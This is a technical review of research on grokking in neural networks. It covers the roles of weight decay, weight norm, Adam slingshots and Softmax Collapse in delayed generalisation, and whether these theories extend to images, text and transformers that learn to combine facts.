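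Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, found a similar decline in a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The paper's abstract says that accuracy collapses to chance, but average test accuracy on addition fell from 97% to 68%, and chance is below 1%. In the network they examined most closely, three key frequencies accounted for about 89% of the embedding's strength at the peak and about 12% after the decline. These frequencies had not changed, so the network still had traces of the rule, but the embedding now also contained many other waves.

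They also randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix. Before the decline, the shuffled matrices looked like noise. Afterwards, the transformer's shuffled matrices averaged about five unusually strong directions per layer, which can happen when a few weights become extremely large. In the digit network, some of the strongest patterns in the weights had come to resemble particular digits, which suggests a late return to memorising.

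The circuit-efficiency theory neither predicts nor rules out a collapse without weight decay, because efficiency matters in the theory only through weight decay. Prakash and Martin make the same point about the digit experiment, where weight decay protected against collapse, which fits the theory well. The addition result could be more damaging, because a network that has grokked should keep the rule indefinitely if it has weight decay and plenty of data. However, the paper does not list the weight decay for that run. Repeating the run with several known weight decay strengths would be a simple test of the theory.

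## Whether grokking needs weight decay or shrinking weights

The weight-norm theory depends on shrinking weights, and the circuit-efficiency theory depends on weight decay. Arguments about these theories often conflate three claims: that a network can't grok without weight decay, that it can't grok unless its weight norm falls, and that the norm controls how long the delay lasts. Networks have grokked without weight decay and with rising norms, so neither is strictly necessary. There is good evidence that the norm affects the length of the delay, but only from small networks.

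### Too slow, or stuck?

Nanda and colleagues found that their transformers took much longer to grok with weaker weight decay, and did not grok at all without weight decay or another form of regularisation. Yet OpenAI's main example of grokking, a run on division, used no weight decay.

Some networks that seem unable to grok may only be slow. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained MLPs on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, with three networks at each decay strength and a limit of 400,000 steps:

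| Decay strength | Networks that grokked | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | – |

They conclude that too little weight decay prevents generalisation, but their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that weaker decay only delays it. Between 0.0001 and 0.001, the delay was almost inversely proportional to the decay strength. If the same relationship holds for weaker decay, the delay should be about 440,000 steps at 0.00005 and 2.2 million at 0.00001, so training would have ended before most of these networks generalised. The failure at 0.002 was different, because those networks never fitted their training set.

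Training time could also explain part of Nanda and colleagues' result. Their standard run lasted 40,000 steps, while OpenAI's network needed about a million. But longer training would help only if the network were still learning, and without weight decay it may have stopped.

### Slingshots

An early explanation for the headline run was that its optimizer became unstable. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) repeated the division task with Adam and no weight decay. Their network fitted the training set by about step 300, but its test accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. In between, the norm of its last layer repeatedly grew rapidly until the training loss spiked and the network got some training examples wrong, then levelled off for a while. The team called each of these cycles a slingshot. The network's features barely changed while the norm was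 growing but changed quickly at the spikes, which was also when test accuracy tended to jump.

The probable cause is that Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which can make the steps far too large when the gradients are tiny. To prevent division by zero, Adam adds a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, to the divisor. Thilak and colleagues analysed a simplified version of Adam on a bowl-shaped loss and found that it is guaranteed to reach the minimum only if the curvature is below 2ε/η, where η is the learning rate. With their settings the limit is 0.00002, compared with 2,000 for plain gradient descent at the same learning rate. They suspect that the growing weights carry the network into a region too curved for Adam, which then overshoots and moves the weights to a different region. Consistent with this, the curvature they measured peaked as each growth phase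 ended.

A larger ε should therefore prevent slingshots, and it did. It also prevented grokking. With ε at 10⁻⁵, the network had not generalised after 500,000 steps. The team concluded that, without explicit regularisation, grokking happens almost exclusively when slingshots begin. *The Slingshot Effect*, the later journal version by Thilak et al., keeps this claim.

The ε experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because a larger ε also shrinks Adam's steps when gradients are small, which could stop a network from learning whether or not slingshots matter.

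Slingshots also can't be the general cause of grokking. With weight decay, Thilak and colleagues' networks generalised sooner and without clear slingshots, and Varma and colleagues saw none in most of their runs. Slingshots appear only with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, but Manir and Rupa's MLPs grokked with gradient descent plus momentum. At most, slingshots explain how some networks grok without weight decay. The cause of slingshots is still uncertain. The forum post *the slingshot helps with learning* explains them in networks that learn sparse parity with a different loss, but the explanation only partly applies to networks trained with cross-entropy.

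### When rounding errors stop training

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that networks often fail to grok without regularisation because rounding errors turn part of the gradient into exactly zero.

The errors occur in the softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, when the computer adds up the exponentials of all the logits. Most training uses 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven digits, so adding 0.00000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. If the right answer's logit is 20 higher than every other, each wrong answer's exponential is only about 0.000000002 times the right answer's. A computer that adds these small terms one at a time loses all of them to rounding, and the right answer's probability comes out as exactly 1. The gradient on the right answer's logit is that probability minus 1, so it is 0. The wrong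 answers' logits still have tiny gradients, but these are not enough to keep the network improving.

Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse. It sets in at a lead of roughly 16 with 32-bit numbers and 36 with 64-bit numbers.

The logits get this large because, once a plain ReLU network gets every training answer right, it can keep reducing its loss just by scaling up its weights, which makes its logits larger without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimization. Soon after their networks had fitted the training data, the updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up the weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 would mean the same direction. Most of the movement therefore only made the networks more confident, until collapse also stopped the small part that was useful.

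To test this, the team trained MLPs on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. When they trained on 40% of the addition table, collapse came before test accuracy improved at all. With more data, test accuracy began to rise and then stopped when collapse set in, which happened later with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. The team also removed the gradients for the right answers at epoch 6,000 from a network that was generalising normally. The network stopped improving, much as the collapsed networks had.

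### Two remedies

One remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that changes much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 20 and the other 112 have logits of −20. With the ordinary softmax, each wrong answer's term is so much smaller than the right answer's that adding it changes nothing, even in 64-bit arithmetic. With StableMax, the right answer's term is 21 and each of the others is 1/21, so the right answer gets a probability of about 80% and the gradient is still large enough for the network to keep learning.

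With this change and no regularisation, the MLP that had been stuck on 40% of the table grokked. So did networks on other standard tasks, including sparse parity, and the method also worked for transformers. The weight norm rose substantially during these runs. Kumar and colleagues had already seen a small network grok with a rising norm, and Singh and colleagues later saw the same with distillation. Prieto and colleagues showed that it can happen on tasks where weight decay had seemed essential. The output weights also ended up concentrated in a few waves, as in Nanda and colleagues' network, which suggests that weight decay isn't needed to produce that structure, though this was only a quick check.

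The other remedy, ⊥Grad, prevents the scaling itself. Before each step, it removes the part of the gradient g that points along the weights w:

g⊥ = g − ((w · g)/(w · w)) w

If the weights are (3, 4) and the gradient is (2, 1), the part of the gradient along the weights is (1.2, 1.6), and the optimizer uses only the remainder, (0.8, −0.6). Prieto and colleagues proved that a small enough step against this remainder still reduces the loss.

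With ⊥Grad, training and test accuracy rose almost together, and in one task the network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. In another comparison, the network generalised sooner with ⊥Grad than with AdamW at the best of several weight decay strengths. A step at right angles to the weights can't reduce their norm, so with plain gradient descent the norm could not have fallen in these runs. These results show that a network can generalise without a falling norm, and that scaling up the logits causes much of the usual delay.

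Label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of each answer, also prevented collapse, but the network never fully generalised. Prieto and colleagues show what stops learning, but not why the gradient that remains leads the network to the general rule.

### Why the reports conflict

If this account is right, a network without weight decay groks only if something else keeps it learning for long enough. One factor is the amount of data. A small training set is easy to fit, so the logits start to grow early and collapse can come before any generalisation. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of their table, while OpenAI trained on half of its table in the division run.

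The loss function also matters. Squared error penalises an output for overshooting its target, so a network can't keep reducing it by scaling up its outputs. This would explain why Kumar and colleagues' networks grokked without regularisation. But it isn't the whole explanation, because networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in Prieto and colleagues' squared-error experiments.

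Slingshots may also help a network escape collapse. Prieto and colleagues suggest that when gradients become zero, Adam's record of their recent size shrinks too, which makes a later step large enough to end the collapse. This could explain how OpenAI's network grokked without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues had found that slingshots can disappear with 64-bit numbers, which also suggests that rounding is involved. Still, Prieto and colleagues regard the connection between slingshots and collapse as an open question. Rerunning the division task at both precisions and recording every collapse and slingshot would help to settle it.

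In this account, weight decay works so reliably because it pulls the weights back along the direction in which naïve loss minimization pushes them. Generalisation still comes late because, at first, scaling up the weights reduces the loss by more than it increases the weight-decay penalty. The account also suggests why L1 regularisation failed to produce grokking in Nanda and colleagues' transformers. Scaling adds most to the largest weights, but L1 pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, whatever its size.

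### Holding the norm fixed

A network can therefore grok while its weight norm rises, but the norm could still affect how long grokking takes. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, June 2026) tested this by holding the norm at chosen values.

They first let small MLPs learn addition modulo 59 freely and recorded the weight norm when test accuracy reached 90%. It was close to 55 and varied by only 1–2% as the training set grew from 30% to 65% of the addition table. In another test, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the time to grok sevenfold but the norm by less than 1%. The norm looks like a threshold that a network must reach before it can generalise.

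In the main experiment, the team rescaled all the weights after every step, starting once the network had memorised its training set, so that the norm stayed at a fixed multiple of its usual value. They trained 16 networks at each setting:

| Norm, relative to its usual value at grokking | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

If the usual norm were a gate, networks held above it would never grok. Instead, they grokked late. The wait was about 19 times as long at the highest norm as at the lowest. A finer set of runs showed that up to 1.25 times the usual norm, the time to grok was proportional to

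e^(7.6ρ)

where ρ is the held norm divided by the usual one. Each increase of 0.1 in ρ therefore roughly doubled the wait. Above 1.25, the wait grew more slowly than this. The usual norm is then simply where weight decay has brought the network by the time it groks.

No network held at 1.30 grokked before step 20,000, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that a high norm prevents grokking. In the same group's May 2026 experiment, three networks with frozen norms failed to grok in 30,000 steps. Their norms were roughly twice the level at which free networks grokked, so they too might have grokked if trained for far longer.

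Networks repeatedly rescaled to stay at exactly the usual norm took about as long to grok as networks that weren't rescaled, so the repeated rescaling itself wasn't responsible. Rescaling only once had little effect, since the norm soon drifted back.

Truong and colleagues also argue that weaker regularisation can't explain the slow runs, because no weight decay setting would bring a free network to such high norms. Their own figures cast doubt on this, since free networks with a decay strength of 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, the same as in the runs held at 1.15. Their comparison included only strengths of 1 and above. They concede that the faster learning at low norms looks just like the effect of stronger weight decay.

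The exponential pattern held for three other moduli at nearly the same rate, and in a one-layer attention model it was about twice as steep. But with a modulus of 31, networks whose norm was held at 0.85 did not grok in the time allowed, so a norm can apparently be too small. On sparse parity, the norm at grokking depended on the amount of training data, and holding the norm high only reproduced the effect of weak weight decay.

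These are all very small networks, and three of the four researchers also wrote the earlier delay formulas. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest outside evidence comes from Manir and Rupa, who recorded the root-mean-square weight when five networks of the same width grokked. The values varied by 14.5%, and each setting had only one run. A ReLU network grokked at almost the same value as one with a smoother activation function, although it took 6.9 times as long. They read this as a threshold that the ReLU network reached later. But the networks' weight norms fell quickly and then levelled off, so networks that grokked at different times on that plateau would have similar values even without a threshold.

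### Layer normalisation and the size of each step

After layer normalisation was added to the attention model, the weight norm had almost no effect on when the model grokked. Layer normalisation rescales the signals, so making the earlier weights larger barely changes the output. The total norm at grokking was no longer consistent, and holding any one group of weights at a high norm at most doubled the delay. Only the norm of the output weights, which come after the last rescaling and set the size of the logits, stayed consistent. This fits Prieto and colleagues' emphasis on logits, since the weight norm seems to matter most when it determines logit size.

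The norm of the weights can also matter because it affects the effective learning rate, which is the size of an update relative to that norm. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) argues that grokking depends on this rate. An update of length 1 at right angles to the weights turns them by about 6 degrees if their norm is 10, but by only 0.6 degrees if it is 100. Shrinking the weights therefore lets the same optimizer change the network's features faster.

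Lyle and colleagues trained transformers on 20% of a modular addition table, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. When they regularly rescaled the weights to keep the norm near its starting value, the networks generalised quickly and consistently. Networks whose norm could vary needed strong weight decay to do the same. This is more evidence that networks can generalise without the norm falling, although holding it fixed also stops it from growing.

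The team then triggered grokking on demand by training networks at an effective learning rate too low for grokking and raising it later, in some cases after several hundred thousand steps. Raising it to 0.01 made the networks grok, but raising it to 0.001 did not. A high effective learning rate was not sufficient by itself, however. When the team added layer normalisation, networks with a fixed norm failed completely until weight decay was applied to the normalisation layers' scale parameters. The team thinks the inputs to the attention layer had become too large to train well.

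Lyle and colleagues' explanation fits Truong and colleagues' results less well. Between Truong and colleagues' lowest and highest weight norms, the relative size of an update fell by only about a third, but the wait grew 19-fold. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the wait only 1.7- to 3.2-fold. The two groups may be describing different kinds of network. Lyle and colleagues' on-demand experiment used layer normalisation, where the size of the weights affects training mainly through the effective learning rate. Truong and colleagues' MLPs had no layer normalisation, so a larger norm also meant larger logits.

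### Networks with the same norm can behave differently

Even when the weight norm affects the timing of grokking, it can't be the only influence. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, took a network that had generalised, identified the connections that mattered most, and retrained only those from their original starting weights. This sparse network generalised much sooner than full networks rescaled to the same starting norm. They conclude that finding a good structure matters more than the norm.

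The comparison shows that the starting norm is not enough to predict the delay. It is weaker evidence about the norm during training, because the researchers matched the norms only at the start, and Truong and colleagues found that the effect of a single rescaling soon disappears. The sparse network also had an advantage, since its connections came from a network that had already learned the rule. The sparse network's norm still fell as its test accuracy rose.

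Merrill and colleagues found that a few neurons grew during grokking while the rest of the network shrank. The total norm reflects both changes, so it can rise or fall depending on which is larger.

Other kinds of regularisation can cause grokking too. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) used regularisers that favour sparse or low-rank weights. According to Truong and colleagues' summary, the ordinary weight norm often grew while these networks generalised, and making a network deeper could produce grokking with no explicit regulariser. If the general rule is simple in several ways, pressure towards any of them may favour it, and a small norm would then be only the kind of simplicity that researchers have studied most.

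### Does gradient descent prefer efficient circuits?

Varma and colleagues call the reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their theory. They think grokking without weight decay makes the theory incomplete rather than wrong. They suggest that gradient descent has its own bias towards the general solution, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of this bias and the effect of weight decay. If so, weaker weight decay should slow grokking but not prevent it.

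With cross-entropy loss and no weight decay, a classifier's weights keep growing, but their direction can slowly approach the one that gives the right answers the largest lead for a given norm. Thilak and colleagues describe other researchers' proofs of versions of this for linear models and some neural networks. A large lead for a given norm is very close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. But this process is extremely slow. In linear models, the remaining gap shrinks roughly as 1/ln t, so it only halves between step 1,000 and step one million. Prieto and colleagues add that Softmax Collapse can end the process early, which would explain why the bias toward that direction often seems to be missing.

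Prakash and Martin's results are a problem for this reply. The networks they trained on digits without weight decay generalised, then later lost much of their accuracy. A steady bias towards efficient circuits should have preserved the general solution, unless those networks had developed a more efficient way to memorise.

Varma and colleagues' idea that the two effects add can be tested by plotting the speed of the transition, defined as 1 divided by the delay, against weight decay. The plot should be a straight line that is still above zero when the decay is zero. In Manir and Rupa's MLP runs, drawing this line from the average delays at weight decays of 0.0001 and 0.0005 implies a delay of about 6 million steps with no decay. But the delays varied so much between networks that the true speed without decay could be zero. The test needs many more runs at very weak decay, with enough numerical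 precision to rule out collapse.

A more specific test would be to look for ungrokking without weight decay. Researchers could switch off weight decay in a network that has grokked and continue training it on a subset well below the critical dataset size. If gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits, test accuracy should eventually fall, at about the same subset size as in Varma and colleagues' experiments. If accuracy stayed high after a very long run, any such bias would have to be very weak. Ordinary softmax with 64-bit numbers would work better here than StableMax, because the proofs about the largest lead assume an exponential kind of loss, and StableMax replaces the exponential.

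## Whether the theories hold for images, text and language models

Most of the evidence for these theories comes from arithmetic tables, permutation groups and sparse parity, where one exact rule gives every answer. Images and ordinary text have no such rule, and networks trained on them in the usual way rarely show a long delay before generalizing. Researchers have mostly had to produce the delay on purpose, by shrinking the training set and enlarging the starting weights. Correctly predicting which settings cause the delay is some evidence for a theory, but it reveals little about how ordinary networks learn.

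### Delays made to order

Liu and colleagues made the first attempt to test this in *Omnigrok*. Their weight-norm theory implies that enlarging a network's starting weights should delay generalization on other kinds of data too, provided the training set is small. They tested this on MNIST, IMDb and QM9. MNIST contains 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and IMDb contains 50,000 film reviews to classify as positive or negative. QM9 is a database of small molecules, and the network had to predict how easily an electric field distorts each one.

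| Data | Training examples | Starting weights | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | Enlarged, to nine times the usual size in some runs | Several strengths | Test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted its training set |
| IMDb | 1,000 | Six times the usual size | 1 | The network fitted its training set within 100 steps and began to generalise near step 1,000 |
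| QM9 | 200 | Three times the usual size | None | Test loss dropped near step 10,000 |

The MNIST result was the closest to the pattern seen on arithmetic. On IMDb the improvement was gradual, and the tenfold gap was much shorter than the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's division run. The molecule run showed a sharp drop, but only in test loss, because the task has no right or wrong answers to count. With the usual starting weights, none of the three tasks produced a delay. The researchers call their set-up slightly nonstandard and the effect relatively weak.

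The IMDb comparison is also hard to interpret because the runs differed in two settings. The run with enlarged weights had a weight decay of 1, while the run with ordinary weights had none.

The theory's further predictions mostly held on MNIST. A larger training set should widen the range of norms at which a network generalises, and more data did shorten the delay in the experiments. The time to generalise should be inversely proportional to weight decay, and it was for strengths between about 0.1 and 1. With weaker decay, the networks generalised sooner than the formula predicts. The researchers suspect this is due to implicit regularisation, the training method's own tendency to favour some solutions over others.

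*Omnigrok* gives the same explanation for the molecules, but the theory fits them less well. Its formula for the delay divides by the strength of weight decay, so without decay the delay should be infinite, yet the test loss fell. The circuit-efficiency theory doesn't explain this either. Late feature learning fits better, since large starting weights make training lazy and Kumar and colleagues' regression networks also learned features without weight decay. But Kumar and colleagues published their theory a year after the molecule result, and confirming it here would require measuring when the molecule network's features changed.

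Varma and colleagues also explain these experiments with their theory. They expect natural data to have efficient generalising circuits, and they suggest that enlarging the initial weights makes those circuits slow to learn, which the theory also requires for grokking. This is reasonable, but they did not use the theory to identify these settings in advance. Kumar and colleagues have better evidence on MNIST, because they removed the delay by rescaling the network's output without changing the initial weight norm.

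Liu and colleagues also tried to explain why digits need this help and arithmetic does not. On arithmetic, a poor internal representation leaves test accuracy at chance, and a good one raises it to 100%. On MNIST, they estimate that a poor representation gives about 95% and a good one 100%. To check this, they blended the real images with artificial ones that are trivial to classify because every pixel equals the correct digit. With all 60,000 images, the blend had little effect on training or test loss. Raw pixels are apparently already close to a good enough representation, so a network has little to gain from improving its representation late in training.

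### A rising norm on handwritten digits

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, used the MNIST set-up to attack the theory that had produced it. The network had three layers, starting weights eight times the usual size and a weight decay of 0.01. In the standard run, the norm fell as the network generalised. Golechha then changed the loss to

L′ = L − δ · Σ w²

which rewards large weights instead of penalising them. With δ at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, a value found by manual search, the network still grokked while its norm kept rising. Golechha concludes that the weight norm does not cause grokking.

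Such a tiny δ can matter because Adam rescales small gradients. If Golechha used Adam's usual ε of 10⁻⁸, a weight with no effect on the training loss grows by about 0.004% per step from the extra term and shrinks by 0.001% from weight decay. Many weights in this network probably have almost no effect on the loss, because pixels near the edge of a digit image are usually blank. Some of the rise in the norm may therefore come from weights that hardly influence the answers, and that part would be little evidence of how the other weights changed.

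The experiment supports only the conclusion that a network can grok without its total norm falling. Kumar et al. and Prieto et al. had evidence for this on other tasks. The result contradicts the strong version of *Omnigrok*, in which the network must come down to a particular range of norms. It doesn't rule out that the norm affects when grokking happens, which Truong et al. later tested by holding the norm fixed.

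Truong and colleagues also overstate Golechha's result, to which they were responding. They say Golechha found grokking on both MNIST and IMDb with a rising norm and even without weight decay. But Golechha's listed settings for MNIST include weight decay, and the norm fell in the IMDb run.

Golechha proposed three replacements for the weight norm. The first is the share of neurons that are nearly inactive, which levelled off just before the network grokked. The second is the sum of −|w| log |w| over all weights, which fell sharply during generalisation whether the norm was rising or falling. The third is how much the output changes when a random 10% of a layer's weights are set to zero. All three take little compute and need no knowledge of the task, but the evidence consists of correlations in a handful of runs. By the standard Golechha applies to the weight norm, these correlations don't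 establish a cause either.

In *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026) ran the MNIST task with three optimizers. As the network generalised, the weight norm rose, fell or stayed about the same, depending on the optimizer. This is better evidence than Golechha's single altered loss, because none of the runs needed a special term to increase the weights.

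Their main purpose was to test the idea that grokking is a late exit from lazy training. In lazy training, the error on the training set splits into independent patterns. Under ordinary gradient descent, each pattern fades at a rate proportional to its strength s in the network's kernel, so weak patterns take very long to learn. The Levenberg-Marquardt method, which uses information about the curvature of the loss, changes the rate to

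s/(μ + s)

where μ is a setting. Suppose the strongest pattern has s = 1 and the weakest has s = 0.001. Ordinary gradient descent learns the weakest 1,000 times more slowly. With μ = 0.001, the rates are about 1 and 0.5, so it takes only twice as long. Jiang and colleagues reasoned that if slow progress through the lazy phase causes the delay, this method should shorten it.

The lazy-training account's prediction held on MNIST, modular addition and a polynomial task. But on MNIST the networks ended with lower test accuracy than with AdamW, and they recovered only when the team switched to AdamW after 2,000 steps. On modular arithmetic with a transformer, a related method made test accuracy rise sooner but left it stuck at about 45%, while Adam reached 100%.

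Jiang and colleagues suggest that accuracy is lower because these methods keep a network close to the lazy regime. If so, the early gain in test accuracy also happened in or near that regime, before much feature learning. The delay on MNIST may then come largely from weak patterns that training fits slowly, as in the linear models that grok, with feature learning adding the last part of the accuracy. This explanation is plausible for digits, which fixed features can classify fairly well, but less so for arithmetic.

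### Film reviews and a gradual threshold

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, by Xuekai Zhu and colleagues, applied the *Omnigrok* recipe to small transformers that classify reviews. The team multiplied the starting weights by 10 and used a weight decay of 0.01. On IMDb, a one-layer transformer had memorised its training reviews by step 20,000, but its test accuracy was still near chance, at 50%. Test accuracy jumped to about 87% at around step 350,000.

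The delay is much longer than the one Liu and colleagues found on the same reviews, and the weight-norm theory roughly predicts its length. With a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay removes 0.001% of each weight per step, so undoing a tenfold enlargement takes about 230,000 steps. Zhu and colleagues used this theory to choose their settings, so the delay was expected. The result shows that the method can produce grokking on text, but not that language models learn this way when their weights haven't been enlarged.

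The critical data size is the smallest number of examples with which a network fits its training set and also reaches a chosen test accuracy. It is easy to locate on modular addition, because networks generalise either almost completely or hardly at all. On IMDb, test accuracy was about 67% with training sets smaller than the proposed critical size and about 80% with larger ones. On Yelp, which is larger, with some 352,000 training reviews, cutting the data to a tenth lowered performance by only about 5%, and delayed generalisation appeared only after this cut. When accuracy changes this gradually, the critical size depends heavily on the chosen test accuracy.

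Zhu and colleagues' threshold is the dataset size at which generalisation first occurs, which they distinguish from Varma and colleagues' D_crit. Finding this threshold doesn't confirm the circuit-efficiency theory, both because of that difference and because nearly every account of learning implies that a network needs some minimum amount of data.

Zhu and colleagues also found that larger networks needed more data. When they widened the hidden layer from 16 to 256 on IMDb, average accuracy across training sets of different sizes fell. Huang and colleagues had found the opposite on modular addition, where wider networks generalised from fewer examples. The two experiments differ in so many ways that neither refutes the other. Zhu and colleagues suspect that their weakly regularised set-up makes reviews unusually hard to learn, and they don't expect the trend to hold for large language models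 trained normally. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to assume that a relation between model size and critical data size found in arithmetic also holds for text.

### Many circuits at once

Varma and colleagues had given a reason to expect gradual changes on natural data. They wrote that good performance on realistic tasks usually depends on many families of circuits. A language model needs some for spelling, some for grammar and some for arithmetic, and these probably differ widely in how fast they develop and how efficient they are. Efficiency is also harder to define on such tasks, because the circuits never fit the training data perfectly.

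In their account, arithmetic is special because it has no circuits intermediate between memorising and generalising ones. Natural data may offer many such circuits, so a network could improve in small steps. The smooth curves on IMDb and Yelp are consistent with this, but they only weakly support the theory, because allowing for intermediate circuits also makes the theory much harder to test outside arithmetic.

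Ungrokking and semi-grokking would be the natural tests of the circuit-efficiency theory. Varma and colleagues looked for them only in arithmetic and permutation groups, and none of the image and text studies described here repeats either test. Zhu and colleagues come closest because they varied the amount of data, but they trained each network from scratch. Prakash and Martin's digit network lost accuracy after grokking, but its training set stayed the same.

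Semi-grokking would be hard even to recognise on IMDb reviews, because a network that stops at 87% may have a mixture of memorising and generalising circuits, or it may have learned all that a one-layer transformer can learn from those reviews. Ungrokking is more practical to test. Researchers could train a digit network on all 60,000 images, then continue training on a few hundred of them with several strengths of weight decay. Networks trained from scratch on so few images will do worse whether or not the theory is right, so researchers would need to check whether the already trained network's accuracy falls to theirs, and whether it ends up the same for every moderate strength of weight decay. Under the theory, the intermediate circuits should make final accuracy decline gradually as the subset shrinks, so a smooth curve would not count against it.

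### Late resistance to adversarial examples

Humayun and colleagues found delayed robustness without enlarging the starting weights. After each training update, they repeatedly adjusted the pixels of test images in the direction that raised the loss. This produced adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool the network. They then measured how many of these the network still classified correctly.

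In one run, they trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on adversarial examples began to rise after about 10,000 steps and nearly equalled ordinary test accuracy after 200,000. They saw similar late rises on MNIST, on two other image collections and in a small language model trained on Shakespeare. The starting weights were the usual size, and only the experiments with MLPs on MNIST used weight decay.

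Humayun and colleagues regard delayed robustness as a form of grokking. One argument for this is that robustness and ordinary generalization both improve in the same late phase, when local complexity around the data falls. In an MNIST network with enlarged weights, ordinary test accuracy and adversarial accuracy both rose late. The two effects may therefore have a common cause, although the researchers say they don't know why the phase comes so late.

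This delayed robustness to adversarial examples isn't grokking by the usual definition, however. The networks had already learned to classify ordinary test images, so the delay was in learning a different, harder task. The test also changes during training, because each new set of adversarial examples targets the network as it is at that moment, whereas the test questions in grokking on arithmetic stay the same.

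The title "Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why" is too strong, even for robustness. Adding batch normalisation, a common step that rescales signals using averages over a batch of examples, removed the effect or delayed it considerably. The researchers therefore left batch normalisation out of their main experiments, although many practical image networks use it.

An attack that follows gradients can also fail because the gradients have become extremely small or been rounded to zero, which makes a network look robust when it isn't. Prieto and colleagues' work on rounding errors suggests that networks trained for a long time without weight decay are prone to this problem. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* partly addresses it by reporting delayed robustness under AutoAttack, which combines several different attacks, for an MNIST network,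 a model trained on Shakespeare, and Pythia 160M, a language model trained on a large mixed collection of text. The permitted changes were far smaller for Pythia than for the MNIST digits (0.001 compared with 0.03), so the Pythia result may have little practical meaning.

None of the main theories predicted delayed robustness. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) came closest, arguing that smaller weights make a network less sensitive to small changes, which also helps it generalise. In its experiments on MNIST and modular addition, the weight norm usually began to fall before test accuracy rose. Shrinking weights can't be the general explanation of Humayun and colleagues' results, since most of their networks had no weight decay to shrink them. When they did vary weight decay, increasing it sometimes made the late phase start earlier and sometimes later. The evidence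 seems to favour treating delayed robustness as a separate effect from grokking, which neither the weight-norm theory nor the circuit-efficiency theory has to explain. If it is a kind of grokking, both theories have difficulty accounting for it.

### Learning to combine facts

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, by Boshi Wang and colleagues, studies a task closer to language, although its facts are artificial. The team tested whether a transformer can learn to combine facts internally, without writing out the middle step. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. They generated a random network of 2,000 entities with 20 basic facts about each, then trained an eight-layer transformer on all the basic facts and many of the combinations.

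The transformer fitted its training set after about 14,000 steps, but it still got fewer than 10% of unseen combinations right. Accuracy then rose slowly, becoming nearly perfect after about 50 times as many steps. This delay is directly comparable with the original one because the model trained repeatedly on the same examples and the test questions came from the same source as the training questions. The data are less comparable with natural language, since each entity and relation was a single meaningless symbol, much as in OpenAI's tables.

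To see what changed, the team replaced one internal state at a time with the state from a different question and counted how often the answer changed. After grokking, the lower layers looked up the first fact and passed on the linking entity (Michelle, in the example), and the upper layers looked up the second fact. The lower layers' part was largely in place when the delay began, but the connection from the linking entity to the answer was very weak and strengthened during the delay. Before it strengthened, the transformer probably went straight from the question to a memorised answer. These results agree with the gradual circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues found on modular addition.

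Wang and colleagues explain the switch by circuit efficiency, using the number of stored facts as a stand-in for weight norm. With N basic facts and φ training combinations for each, memorising requires storing N(1 + φ) facts. The generalising circuit stores at most 2N, because its upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second step. In the run described above, φ was 7.2, so memorising required 8.2N stored facts, at least four times as many as generalising. When the team raised φ to 18, the transformer reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen combinations before it had finished fitting the training set.

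The theory is an after-the-fact explanation here, but it has some success. It implies that stronger weight decay should speed up grokking, and the team confirmed this. It can also explain why, even after 2 million steps, the transformer never learned to combine basic facts that the team had held back from every training combination. Storing a second copy of those facts in the upper layers would increase the weight norm without improving the fit to the training data. An efficient circuit is only the one that fits the training set with the smallest weight norm, so it generalises only as far as that requires.

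The transformer did generalise to the held-back facts on a different task, which was to compare the attributes of two entities. It looked up both facts in the same lower layers, so it needed no second copy of the facts. The total weight norm alone can't easily explain why the two tasks differ, because the important difference is where the network stores its facts.

The same count suggests a test of ungrokking outside arithmetic, because it implies that memorising becomes more efficient when φ falls below about 1. Researchers could remove most of the combinations from a grokked transformer's training set, keep all the basic facts, and continue training. If the theory is right, the model should eventually go back to memorising the remaining combinations and lose its ability to work out new ones. The count ignores the size of the weights needed for everything except storage, so the real threshold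 could be some way from 1.

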